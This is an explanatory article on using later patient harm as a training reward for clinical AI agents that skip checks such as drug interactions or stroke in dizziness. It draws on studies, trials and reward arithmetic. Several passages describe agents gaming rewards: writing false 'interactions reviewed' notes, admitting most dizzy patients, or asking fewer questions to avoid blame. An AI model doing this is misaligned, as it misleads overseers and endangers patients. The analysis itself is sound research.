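# Patient harm as a delayed reward signal for missed clinical checks

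## What is a missed clinical check, and why would anyone reward it by later harm?

A clinical check means weighing one specific risk before deciding what to do for a patient. The risk may be an interaction between two medicines, a contraindication (a condition that rules a treatment out), or a diagnosis that would explain the same symptoms as the obvious one but is more dangerous. Clinicians make these checks routinely, and developers expect the same of clinical AI agents, which are programs that use language models to read a patient's record, call tools such as a drug database, and draft or place orders.

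Some checks leave a trace. A pharmacist who looks up two drugs in an interaction database leaves a query in its log, and a doctor who worries about a patient's kidneys orders a blood test. Other checks happen entirely in thought. A doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic remembers what else the patient takes and picks a different one, but the record shows only the final choice. This is an untraced check, one that leaves no order, click or result by which anyone could verify it. An omission is a needed check that nobody made, and it can look identical to an untraced check in the record.

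### What a note proves

Anyone can write "interactions reviewed" in a note without reviewing anything. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared human doctors' notes with what they actually did. Observers shadowed and audio-recorded nine emergency medicine residents through 180 patient encounters, after telling them that the study concerned how they spent their time. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the body systems that the residents had documented asking about. For physical examinations, the observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems whose entry described something an onlooker could see. The study is small and comes from one training programme. The unsupported entries were also concentrated where they mattered less. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the documented abdominal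 examination lacked support in 3 of 55 instances, compared with 27 of 33 for the ears, nose and throat.

Still, Berdahl and colleagues could score only questions asked aloud and examinations that someone could watch. Of 1,701 examination entries, 272 contained nothing an observer could have verified, such as "respirations unlabored." An observer also couldn't verify that a clinician had silently considered a drug interaction.

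An AI agent's activity log can expose some omissions because it records which files the agent opened and which tools it called, but it doesn't show what the agent made of those files. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a test in which some case files held a document altered to mislead. Of 268 erroneous statements, agents wrote 29 without ever opening that document. For the other 239, the log shows only that the agent opened it. Agents opened the document in 83% of the episodes with a serious error and in 83% of those without one.

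*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health agents that talk to patients, relies on the same kind of trace. To earn a "good" safety grade, an agent must use its tools to check medicines, allergies and interactions, rather than "just mentioning them generically". The rubric sensibly makes an exception when the patient's profile already contains the relevant facts, but then the check may happen only in the agent's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is limited evidence of a check because the agent wrote it.

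We also can't infer from an agent's knowledge that it did the check. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that models often placed a drug in the right therapeutic class but still didn't do the safety check a clinician would expect. One model wrote that a drug was now mainly known in a different form, and chose it anyway.

### A prescription and a dizzy patient

A patient on warfarin develops a urinary tract infection. Warfarin slows clotting, which protects people with an irregular heartbeat or an artificial heart valve, but the margin between too little and too much is narrow. Doctors track its effect with the international normalized ratio (INR), a blood test of clotting time. Higher values mean slower clotting, and the usual target is 2 to 3. An agent now prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic also called cotrimoxazole. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues,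 2023) describes two probable ways the drugs interact. The antibiotic inhibits CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks down warfarin, and it disrupts the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. The patient's ordinary warfarin dose is now, in effect, too high.

In *Hemorrhage during warfarin therapy associated with cotrimoxazole*, Fischer and colleagues searched the health records of 134,637 older people on warfarin in Ontario and found 2,151 who had been hospitalized with upper gut bleeding. These patients had almost four times the odds of having received cotrimoxazole in the previous 14 days, compared with matched patients. Amoxicillin and ampicillin showed no significant association with bleeding. In another study that Vega and colleagues review, the odds of hospital admission for gut bleeding peaked six to ten days after the antibiotic. Checking for this interaction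 takes seconds and leads to a different antibiotic, or to closer INR monitoring and perhaps a lower dose of warfarin.

In the dizziness case, a patient comes to an emergency department with vertigo. The cause is usually harmless, often a disorder of the inner ear. Seetge and Tarnutzer (2026), in *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness*, put stroke at 3.2 to 5.5% of acute dizziness presentations. They report that emergency departments initially miss about half of the strokes in which dizziness is the only symptom. *Hyperacute assessment of vertigo in suspected stroke* cites a review that puts the figure at 40%, compared with 17% for strokes of all kinds.

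A scan does not reliably catch a stroke that the examination missed. In dizzy patients, plain CT has a sensitivity of 7 to 28.5%, according to Seetge and Tarnutzer. Even diffusion-weighted MRI, the most sensitive routine scan, misses about one in five strokes of this type during the first day or two. A trained examiner can improve the chance of detection at the bedside with HINTS, a set of three eye-movement tests, but only in patients who have nystagmus, which is involuntary, repetitive eye movement.

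An examination or a scan leaves a trace, but the thought that prompts it, such as the suspicion of a stroke, does not. An agent that never considered a stroke and one that considered it and dismissed it on good grounds may both send the patient home with a diagnosis of benign vertigo. No look-up table will flag this patient in the way that a drug database can flag warfarin with cotrimoxazole.

Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, looked for such patients in linked hospital records from nine US states. In 12.7% of 187,188 stroke admissions, the patient had visited an emergency department within the previous 30 days and gone home with a diagnosis unrelated to the brain's blood vessels. In 1.2% of all the admissions, that diagnosis was dizziness or headache. Visits for dizziness and headache clustered in the few days before the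 stroke admission, whereas visits for back or abdominal pain were spread evenly over the month. This is good evidence that many of the dizziness and headache visits were missed strokes. The paper uses a definition of diagnostic error that depends on later results: a diagnosis "missed, wrong, or delayed, as detected by some subsequent definitive test" or finding. The researchers point out that an error in this sense need not involve bad reasoning, be preventable or cause harm.

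### Rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its actions, and the score is called the reward. The agent chooses each action using a rule called the policy, which training shifts towards actions that preceded higher scores. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, puts the vocabulary in clinical terms. The state is the patient's condition as described by the data, and an action is an intervention such as a dose of intravenous fluid. The reward may combine short-term measures of severity with final outcomes such as survival.

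An outcome reward is a training score computed only from how the case ended. For the warfarin patient, it could be 1 if the next 30 days pass without a bleed and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a training score for the steps taken along the way, regardless of the outcome, such as a point for querying the interaction database or for examining the dizzy patient's eye movements. Credit assignment means working out which earlier action deserves the reward or blame for a later result. With a process reward, much of this is done before training because someone has decided which steps count, while with an outcome reward it has to happen during training.

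Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one method for training language models on either kind of reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) describes using GRPO to train agents in simulated clinics, with the model making eight attempts at the same case. Each attempt receives a score, and the policy update depends on how the attempts compare with one another.

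Suppose a model attempts the warfarin case eight times. In six attempts it chooses nitrofurantoin, another antibiotic for urinary infections, and scores 1. In the other two it chooses trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the simulated patient bleeds, and it scores 0. The simplest method subtracts the group average of 0.75 from each score, which gives +0.25 for each success and −0.75 for each failure, and applies the result to every word in that attempt. If the model wrote "interactions reviewed" in one of the six without reviewing anything, and chose nitrofurantoin out of habit, the update strengthens the false statement along with the good choice. Murphy and Saenz describe the same problem for an agent that asks several questions before it acts, where the final score does not identify which questions changed the decision and which were wasted.

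If all eight attempts had received the same score, the model would have learned nothing from comparing them. The method also needs a simulator, or some other way to score eight answers to one case, because a real patient can experience the outcome of only one.

### Outcome and process before machine learning

Researchers who assess hospitals and doctors faced this choice long ago. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005) distinguishes three things an assessor can examine. Outcomes are results such as recovery, restored function and survival. Process is the care itself, including whether the doctor gathered the right information, justified the diagnosis and carried out the treatment competently. Structure is the setting, including facilities and staff qualifications. The paper, reprinted in 2005, first appeared in 1966 in the journal of the Milbank Memorial Fund, which credits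 its framework with guiding quality measurement ever since (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2016). Outcome and process rewards are outcome and process measures used as training scores.

Donabedian called outcomes, by and large, "the ultimate validators" of the quality of care, but he also noted that many things besides care influence them, that some take decades to appear, and that a bad result does not show where the fault lay. He considered judgements of process less stable and less final, but perhaps closer to the question of whether a doctor practises properly. These judgements require someone to specify the standards first, and they depend on what an assessor can find out. Donabedian doubted the usual source, the medical record, because it is unclear whether assessors who use it are rating the care or the record. Sending a colleague to watch does not fully solve this, because not everything a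 doctor does is explicit, and the assessment has to exclude whatever the colleague cannot observe, including untraced checks.

Donabedian was writing about assessment, which mostly leaves care unchanged. A reward changes the behaviour it scores, so a flaw in the measure that would make a ranking of hospitals less accurate can, in training, cause an agent to learn bad behaviour.

### The argument for using harm, and what it requires

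If neither the note nor the log can show that an agent made an untraced check, one could instead score the agent by what later happens to its patients. The best argument for doing so is that a fluent note may fool a human or model grader, but its wording can't lower a patient's INR or stop a bleed. Over enough warfarin patients, an agent that only writes "interactions reviewed" should see more of them bleed than an agent that weighs the interaction and acts on it. An outcome reward can pick up that difference without anyone inspecting the reasoning, and few other signals could detect an untraced check at all.

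An outcome reward would also spare developers from having to foresee every hazard. A process reward for interactions covers only the pairs of drugs that somebody thought to list, while an outcome reward also covers hazards that nobody has described yet, as long as they harm people. The reward can in principle arrive late, and Perera and colleagues count learning from delayed rewards, without a label for every decision, among the attractions of reinforcement learning. The hospital data lend the idea some support, since the Ontario bleeds and the strokes in nine states were statistically associated with what clinicians had decided days earlier. However, both findings drew on well over a hundred thousand records, whereas a reward applies to one decision about one patient.

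An adverse outcome is harm to a patient that appears after the decision. It is attributable harm if it would not have happened had the agent made the check and acted on it. For an agent to learn to make the check from attributable harm, every link in the following chain has to hold.

| Link | Warfarin case | Dizziness case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | The patient takes warfarin and needs an antibiotic | A stroke is causing the dizziness |
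| Check omitted | The agent never weighs the interaction | The agent never considers a stroke |
| Decision changed by the omission | It prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which it would otherwise have avoided or monitored | It sends home a patient whom it would otherwise have examined further |
| Harm occurs | The patient bleeds | A larger stroke follows |
| Harm recorded | A hospital enters the bleed in records that developers can link to the prescription | The second hospital visit appears in records that developers can link to the first |
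| Harm attributed | Someone traces the bleed to the interaction that the agent ignored | Someone traces the damage to the diagnosis that the agent never considered |
| Reward delivered | A low score reaches the policy that chose the antibiotic | A low score reaches the policy that chose the discharge |

The chain from a missed check to recorded harm can break at each step. An agent can skip the check and still happen to pick a safe antibiotic. Many patients who receive the wrong antibiotic never bleed. Harm that does occur can also go unrecorded. Newman-Toker and colleagues, for example, could not count patients who went home from the emergency department and died of a stroke without a further admission.

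Attribution fails when a bleed has several possible causes or when one decision rested on several checks. Patient risk also confounds attribution, because sicker patients both receive more checks and suffer more harm. Across many cases, this can make a careful agent look dangerous. The reward also arrives late, and developers may have retrained or replaced the policy by then.

Prevented harm does not appear in the chain. When an agent considers the drug interaction and prescribes something else, the patient does not bleed, and the record looks the same as that of a patient who was never in danger.

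## How often does a skipped check end in a recorded harm?

Multiplying the probabilities of the links in this chain gives the share of encounters from which an agent could learn that it should have made the check. The shares in the table are illustrative, and they merge some of the links. The 1% covers omissions that change the decision and then hurt the patient, and the 30% covers harms that are both recorded and traced to the omission.

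| Step | Assumed share | Encounters remaining out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 2% of encounters | 20,000 |
| Check omitted | 20% of those | 4,000 |
| Patient harmed as a result | 1% of omissions | 40 |
| Harm recorded and attributed | 30% of harms | 12 |

Twelve signals per million encounters is about one in 83,000. At that rate, an agent needs about 250,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one signal. Of the 4,000 omissions, 3,988 (99.7%) carry no penalty in the score.

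If harm follows 10% of omissions, the rate rises to one signal in about 8,300 encounters. The rate falls as the agent improves, leaving it fewer signals to learn from. Under the original harm assumption, once training has cut the omission rate from 20% to 2%, a signal comes only once in about 833,000 encounters.

Studies of prescribing software suggest that the first two shares are about the right size. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) reports that 6.6% of electronic prescription attempts in three US states set off a safety alert. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit that the physician had not taken. Multiplying the two gives omissions in about 0.6% of prescriptions, compared with 0.4% of encounters in the table. The studies covered different patients, so this is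 only a rough check.

Recorded harm from medicines is uncommon. An adverse drug event is an injury caused by a medicine, whether or not anyone made an error. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a study that used several algorithms to screen outpatients' electronic records for these events. The study found one event for every seven patient-years, and most were not considered preventable.

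### Eight attempts at one case

With a simulator, a developer doesn't have to wait for hazardous cases to turn up. Suppose a developer uses only cases that contain the hazard to train an agent with GRPO in groups of eight attempts, and the agent skips the check every time. With the shares above, each attempt ends in a recorded and attributed harm with probability 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. The probability that a group contains no such harm is 0.997⁸, or about 97.6%. In those groups, all eight scores are equal, so the agent learns nothing from them.

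The remaining 2.4% of groups nearly always contain a single harm. The average score is then 0.875, so the attempt that ended in harm gets −0.875 and each of the others gets +0.125. All eight attempts skipped the check, and only luck determined which one ended in harm, so the update reinforces the omission in seven attempts and discourages it in one.

To learn the check, the agent needs groups in which some attempts make it and others don't. If the attempts split evenly, only the four that skip the check can end in this harm, and about 1.2% of such groups contain a case of it. In those groups, the three attempts that skipped the check but didn't end in harm receive the same +0.125 as the four that made it. Only omissions ever receive the −0.875, so there is a signal, but it emerges only as an average over a great many groups.

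A developer could make the simulated harm more likely, but would then have to decide in advance which omissions hurt patients and how often. Outcome rewards were supposed to spare developers that work. The developer could also reward intermediate milestones, which occur far more often than harms.

### How many alerts prevent one injury?

For about two decades, prescribing software has interrupted clinicians with warnings about drug interactions, allergies and doses. Each alert prompts a check, so the number of alerts per prevented injury gives some idea of how rarely a check changes the patient's outcome.

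*An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts* (Weingart, Simchowitz, Padolsky and colleagues, 2009) examined 279,476 prescriptions that had triggered alerts in Massachusetts in the first half of 2006. An expert panel reviewed a sample of common interaction alerts and estimated how likely each was to precede an adverse drug event and how severe the event would be. The study did not count actual injuries. On the panel's estimates, the alerts had probably prevented 402 adverse drug events, or one for every 331 alerts. The panel's uncertainty was large, with an interquartile range of 133 to 846 events prevented, or from one for about every 1,000 alerts to one for about every 160.

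Most of these events would have been minor. The estimates imply 39 fewer hospital admissions, or about one admission avoided per 3,400 alerts. Admissions are the kind of harm most likely to appear in records that a developer could use.

Just 10% of the alerts accounted for 60% of the prevented events. If the 10% refers to alerts fired rather than types of alert, the most useful tenth prevented about one event per 55 alerts, and the rest about one per 745.

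Genco, Forster and colleagues (2016), in *Clinically inconsequential alerts*, searched the charts of 4,581 emergency patients at one academic hospital for actual adverse drug events and found 14, eight of them due to opioids. They judged that the alerts could not have prevented any of the 14. But clinicians accepted 46 opioid alerts, in 38 patients, that the researchers credited with averting a potential event. NEJM Journal Watch gives the total number of opioid alerts as 4,692, or about 123 for each event the researchers judged to have been averted.

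Neither ratio gives the probability that a skipped check will hurt someone. Alerts fire for trivial hazards and hazards the clinician has already considered. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, only 28 of 382 alert cases were clinically relevant, although the sample consisted of drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. A clinician who checks selectively should need fewer checks to prevent one injury than the software needs alerts.

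A 2024 review by Lampe, Grosser and colleagues, *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, found a significant benefit in nine of 15 studies whose main outcome was a process measure, such as prescribing errors, but in only one of the five studies whose main outcome was harm. Five studies are too few to tell whether the decision support software failed to prevent harm or there was too little harm to show a difference.

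*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat more favourable results. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the 69 studies reviewed. Only ten or eleven studies reported patient outcomes (the review gives both counts), and seven of these found a benefit. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the review's quality criteria.

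One trial in this review tested an alert that all but blocked clinicians from ordering warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. The trial ended early because the alert sometimes delayed an antibiotic that the patient needed, or led clinicians to stop warfarin inadvertently. Bell and colleagues report no detrimental outcome from these treatment problems, so a reward based on patient outcomes would not have reflected them, even though they were visible in the patients' treatment.

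### A trial of an AI assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide primary care. Its medical record system includes AI Consult, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant runs in the background, reads what the clinician enters, and in effect prompts clinical checks by showing a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detects.

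Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the AI assistant. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

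Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events. The team lost touch with only 90 patients. Few developers could expect to record harm this thoroughly from routine data.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The crude failure rate was higher with the assistant, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). In absolute terms, the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't show whether there is a modest benefit or none.

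Measures of process gave a much clearer result from far fewer patients. Experts rated the documentation of 2,000 encounters. With the assistant, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the note and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below one in 1,000 for each.

Part of that gain may come from better-written notes, because the experts were judging notes and the software let clinicians copy the assistant's suggestions into them. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in what clinicians prescribed. The adjusted odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.55, although this comparison covered only 315 patients with a fever.

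The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts. It rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. The whole assistant group had 102 treatment failures. Even if each failure had resulted from a different one of these unjustified responses, about six in seven of the responses would not have led to one. The real proportion is probably higher, since treatment also fails for other reasons.

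Serious harm was rarer still. The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths in nearly 10,000 visits. Independent reviewers concluded that these patients had received appropriate care and that the assistant had caused none of the events. An agent whose only reward signal was serious harm would have had 33 bad outcomes to learn from, none of which the reviewers attributed to a mistake.

Agweyu and colleagues write that detecting modest differences in rare events, meaning hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients. They cite simulations by outside academics, received as a personal communication. Epocrates, a medical reference service, applies the number to "modest outcome gains" in general. This is too broad, because treatment failure was about six times as common as admission or death and would need fewer patients.

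*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study at the same clinics, found a similar gap between process and outcome. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant. Independent physicians who reviewed the documentation found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several authors worked at OpenAI, and the ratings again depended on notes that the assistant could have improved.

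Clinicians also got frequent feedback on the process. The assistant's initial output was red in 45% of visits early in the study and 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors before the assistant flagged them. They got a warning in every second or third visit, whereas the illustrative chain gives one harm signal in 83,000.

### How many patients would settle the question?

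A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each arm of a study that compares two rates of harm, p₁ and p₂:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. The numerator also includes the random variation in the two rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

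| Harm rate falls from | To | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 70,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which would have meant that the assistant prevented half of them. Their target of 9,000 patients was well above twice 2,300 because it allowed for dropouts and clustering. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one adds less information than a patient of a different clinician would. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that clustering raised the required number by half. On the same assumption, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 32,000 patients in total, and a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% takes about 211,000.

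The formula also agrees reasonably well with the simulations behind the 100,000 figure. Roughly 0.4% of patients without the assistant were admitted or died, compared with 0.3% of patients with it. By the formula, confirming a difference of that size takes about 55,000 patients per arm, or 110,000 in total, before allowing for clustering.

The simulator requires far fewer attempts because every case in it contains the hazard. Distinguishing a 0.3% rate of recorded harm from zero takes about 2,600 attempts that skip the check and 2,600 that make it. This is feasible for one hazard, but an agent has to learn many.

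### Would millions of encounters be enough?

Even at one signal per 83,000 encounters, a large health system could collect a useful number of signals. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day, which gives about four signals a year on the illustrative figures. A system with ten million encounters a year would produce about 120. If an agent handled all those encounters, 120 traced harms might well be enough to show that it had a problem with a common interaction.

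The same system does much worse with a rare hazard. Suppose a dangerous combination of drugs comes up in one encounter in 10,000, and the other shares stay the same. Ten million encounters a year then contain 1,000 hazardous cases, 200 omissions and two injuries, with an expected 0.6 traced harms. Pooling records from several health systems would raise that number, but there will always be rarer combinations. If a hazard is common enough to produce traced harms regularly, somebody has probably already put it in a drug database, where a process reward could cover it.

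Pooling could help if an agent learned a general habit of checking from the common hazards and applied it to the rare ones. But the outcome data would contain too few rare harms to show whether this had happened.

These figures all assume that someone traces each harm to the omission that caused it. Without tracing, the agent's score depends on every bad outcome, whatever its cause. Suppose that 2% of patients have a bad outcome, as in the Kenyan trial, and that perfect checking would prevent the 40 harms per million encounters in the first table. The rate of bad outcomes would fall from 2.000% to 1.996%. Detecting that difference would require about 190 million encounters per arm, according to the formula.

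## Can a harm be traced back to the check that was missed?

The estimate of one signal per 83,000 encounters assumed that someone records and traces 30% of the harms. A reward requires judging whether a missed check caused the harm in an individual case, but hospitals and researchers trace harms mostly to measure and improve care across many patients.

### Looking back from a stroke

For missed diagnoses, researchers can use Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE). They search billing and insurance records for a dangerous disease that turns up soon after a visit for a symptom with many harmless causes. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of stroke and headache. Researchers can start from the disease and look back, or from the symptom and look forward.

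Newman-Toker and colleagues looked back from stroke admissions and found 28,248 recent emergency visits after which the patient had gone home. In 4,439 of these visits, the emergency department had already diagnosed a problem with the brain's blood vessels, so they were not missed diagnoses. The researchers then compared the mix of diagnoses at all 28,248 visits with the usual mix among emergency patients who go home. The expected counts below are the usual percentages multiplied by 28,248.

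| Diagnosis at the earlier visit | Visits found | Visits expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 1,036 | 432 | 604 |
| Headache | 1,450 | 749 | 701 |
| Back problems | 677 | 864 | None |
| Abdominal pain | 647 | 1,251 | None |

Back and abdominal pain serve as controls because they are rarely symptoms of a stroke. If people about to have a stroke visited emergency departments more often for every complaint, there would also be extra visits for back and abdominal pain. There aren't, which makes it more likely that many of the extra dizziness and headache visits were missed strokes.

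A forward-looking analysis starts with everyone sent home with a diagnosis of benign dizziness and counts the strokes that follow. Suppose 30 of 10,000 such patients are admitted with a stroke within a month, compared with 10 in a similar group of 10,000 people without dizziness. The excess is 20 strokes, but the count doesn't show which 20 of the 30 patients had a stroke that the first doctor missed.

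### From an excess to one patient

*Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* argues that SPADE measures errors on average and is hard to interpret for an individual because it lacks traceability. That is right, although the population figures give a rough probability for a single visit. Of the 1,036 dizziness visits, 604 (58%) were above the expected number. The expected number may be too high, since even the control complaints had fewer visits than expected. Scaling it down in proportion to the shortfall for back problems raises the share to 67%, and using the shortfall for abdominal pain raises it to 78%.

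The timing of a visit also helps separate excess visits from coincidental ones. After a minor stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that often precedes a stroke), about three-quarters of the 30-day risk of a major stroke falls in the first week. If the 604 excess visits followed the same pattern and the 432 coincidental ones were spread evenly over the month, about 82% of the dizziness visits in the week before the stroke would be excess visits, compared with about 31% of those earlier in the month.

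A developer could therefore penalise a discharge two days before a stroke more heavily than one four weeks before. Some penalties would still be for coincidental strokes, but such random errors partly cancel out over many cases. The larger problem is that the penalised visits all ended with a dizzy patient going home. Newman-Toker and colleagues found that the odds of a probable miss were more than six times as high on days when an emergency department admitted its smallest share of patients as on days when it admitted its largest. The association doesn't prove that admitting more patients prevents misses, but an agent could reduce its penalties by admitting nearly everyone who is dizzy, without learning to consider a stroke.

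The records also can't show that anyone made a mistake. Newman-Toker and colleagues had no access to the charts, so they inferred every misdiagnosis and could not tell how many of the patients had received appropriate brain imaging. The probable misses included 81 people who had left the emergency department against medical advice, and some of their doctors may have wanted to continue the evaluation.

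### Triggers and chart review

Someone usually has to read the chart to judge a single case. Hospitals can't review every chart, so the prevailing approach, according to Khan and colleagues, has two stages. An algorithm called an electronic trigger first searches health records and flags patients with warning signs, such as an unexpected return or a sudden escalation of care. Reviewers then assess the flagged charts with a standard instrument.

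The choice of trigger determines how many flagged charts contain no error. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, Taylor, Sangal and colleagues (2024) consider existing trigger tools in emergency care too sensitive because many of the charts they flag show no lapse in quality. Newman-Toker and colleagues note that return visits in general predict errors poorly, but that specific symptom-disease pairs have worked better.

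Their data illustrate the trade-off. A trigger for any non-stroke diagnosis in the month before a stroke admission would flag 23,809 patients. Limiting it to dizziness and headache would flag 2,243, each much more likely to be a real missed diagnosis. But the narrow trigger would exclude, for example, a patient whose stroke in the cerebellum was misdiagnosed as gastroenteritis. Some of the other diagnoses also clustered in the days before the stroke, so the narrow trigger probably leaves out many missed diagnoses.

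For the second stage, reviewers often use the revised Safer Dx instrument. It has 13 statements about the diagnostic process, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first 12 ratings do not count toward a score and only guide the reviewer's answer to the last statement, which determines whether a diagnostic error occurred. Reviewers therefore consider the same aspects of each case, but judge whether there was an error from their overall impression.

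*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* describes how this works in practice. Two experienced internists trained on five patients and then read each record independently. A rating of 5 or more on the last statement meant an error, 3 or 4 meant "unsure", and 2 or less meant no error. The internists took disagreements and unsure cases to meetings with senior colleagues. These meetings produced a single verdict for each case, but another pair of reviewers might have reached a different one.

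Reviewers also need to agree on what an error is. Newman-Toker and colleagues defined it by what later tests showed. Khan and colleagues list another definition, a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis from the evidence available at the time, whether or not the patient came to harm. If a dizzy patient has a normal examination and then a stroke three days later, the case can count as an error under the first definition but not the second. Developers who trained an agent on the first definition would penalise it for missing diagnoses that nobody could have made at the time.

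The second definition is fairer, but it depends on what the record contains. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of patient records in 21 English general practices, counted an error only where there was clear evidence that someone could have acted differently. A doctor who notes involuntary eye movements in a dizzy patient and does nothing further leaves evidence of a missed opportunity, but a doctor who never looks at the patient's eyes may leave none. An agent trained on these judgments could improve its score by asking fewer questions, because the answers might later count against it.

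Chart review is also slow and requires clinical skill, so it remains largely confined to research and academic settings, according to Khan and colleagues. A developer who wanted a verdict on every flagged case would be tempted to have a language model read the charts.

### Did the drug cause the bleed?

For medicines, reviewers usually ask whether the drug caused the injury and whether anyone could have prevented it. The 1981 Naranjo scale addresses the first question with ten items that each add or subtract points. A total of 9 or more classifies the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as a probable one and 1 to 4 as a possible one.

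When the patient on warfarin bleeds a week after starting trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a reviewer can use the scale to assess whether warfarin caused the bleed. Warfarin gets 1 point for earlier reports of the same reaction and 2 because the bleed began after the patient took the drug. It gets 1 more if the patient improves once doctors stop or reverse it, 1 if objective evidence confirms the bleed, and 2 if nothing else is likely to have caused the bleed. The total of 7 makes warfarin a probable cause. But if an endoscopy finds an ulcer that could have bled by itself, the reviewer subtracts 1 instead of adding the last 2. The total drops to 4, which makes warfarin only a possible cause, so the rating can depend on whether anyone performed an endoscopy.

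Even a firm verdict would be about warfarin, which the patient was already taking. The agent decided to add the antibiotic, so the reviewer also has to judge whether the patient would have bled without the antibiotic.

Preventability scales come closer to identifying the missed check. With the Schumock-Thornton criteria, for example, a reviewer considers whether the drug and dose suited the patient, whether clinicians did the necessary monitoring, and whether an interaction was involved. One unfavourable answer is enough to class the injury as preventable. This bleed involved an interaction, so it counts as preventable even if the prescriber considered the interaction carefully and had no better antibiotic to offer. A reviewer can use the criteria to identify a hazard that a check could have caught, but not to establish whether anyone made the check.

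### Reviewers who know the ending

All these reviews take place after the harm, and reviewers who know how a case ended judge it differently from reviewers who don't. Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how predictable the result was, and outcome bias makes them judge the quality of a decision by its result.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, tested outcome bias on an omission much like the ones that a reward would have to detect. They gave 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners six fictional cases. In each, a trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering or testing for a plausible alternative. One trainee, for instance, treated breathlessness as pneumonia and never considered a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions, identical up to the last paragraph. In one the patient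 recovered, and in the other the trainee had the wrong diagnosis and the patient came to harm.

Supervisors rated the same omission on a scale of 1 to 10, with a pass mark of 6. They gave it an average of 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not, so luck determined whether the average rating was a pass. The supervisors' comments would not have revealed this, because about 97% of the points they made concerned the trainee's process or at least did not mention the outcome. A developer who collected such comments as process feedback would still be collecting judgements influenced by the outcome.

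Both versions contained the same omission, so the generous marks after a recovery are arguably as much of a problem as the harsh ones after harm. Van Sassen and colleagues also cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, physicians found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the diagnostic process was identical. In the other, reviewers were more likely to call care inadequate when a patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

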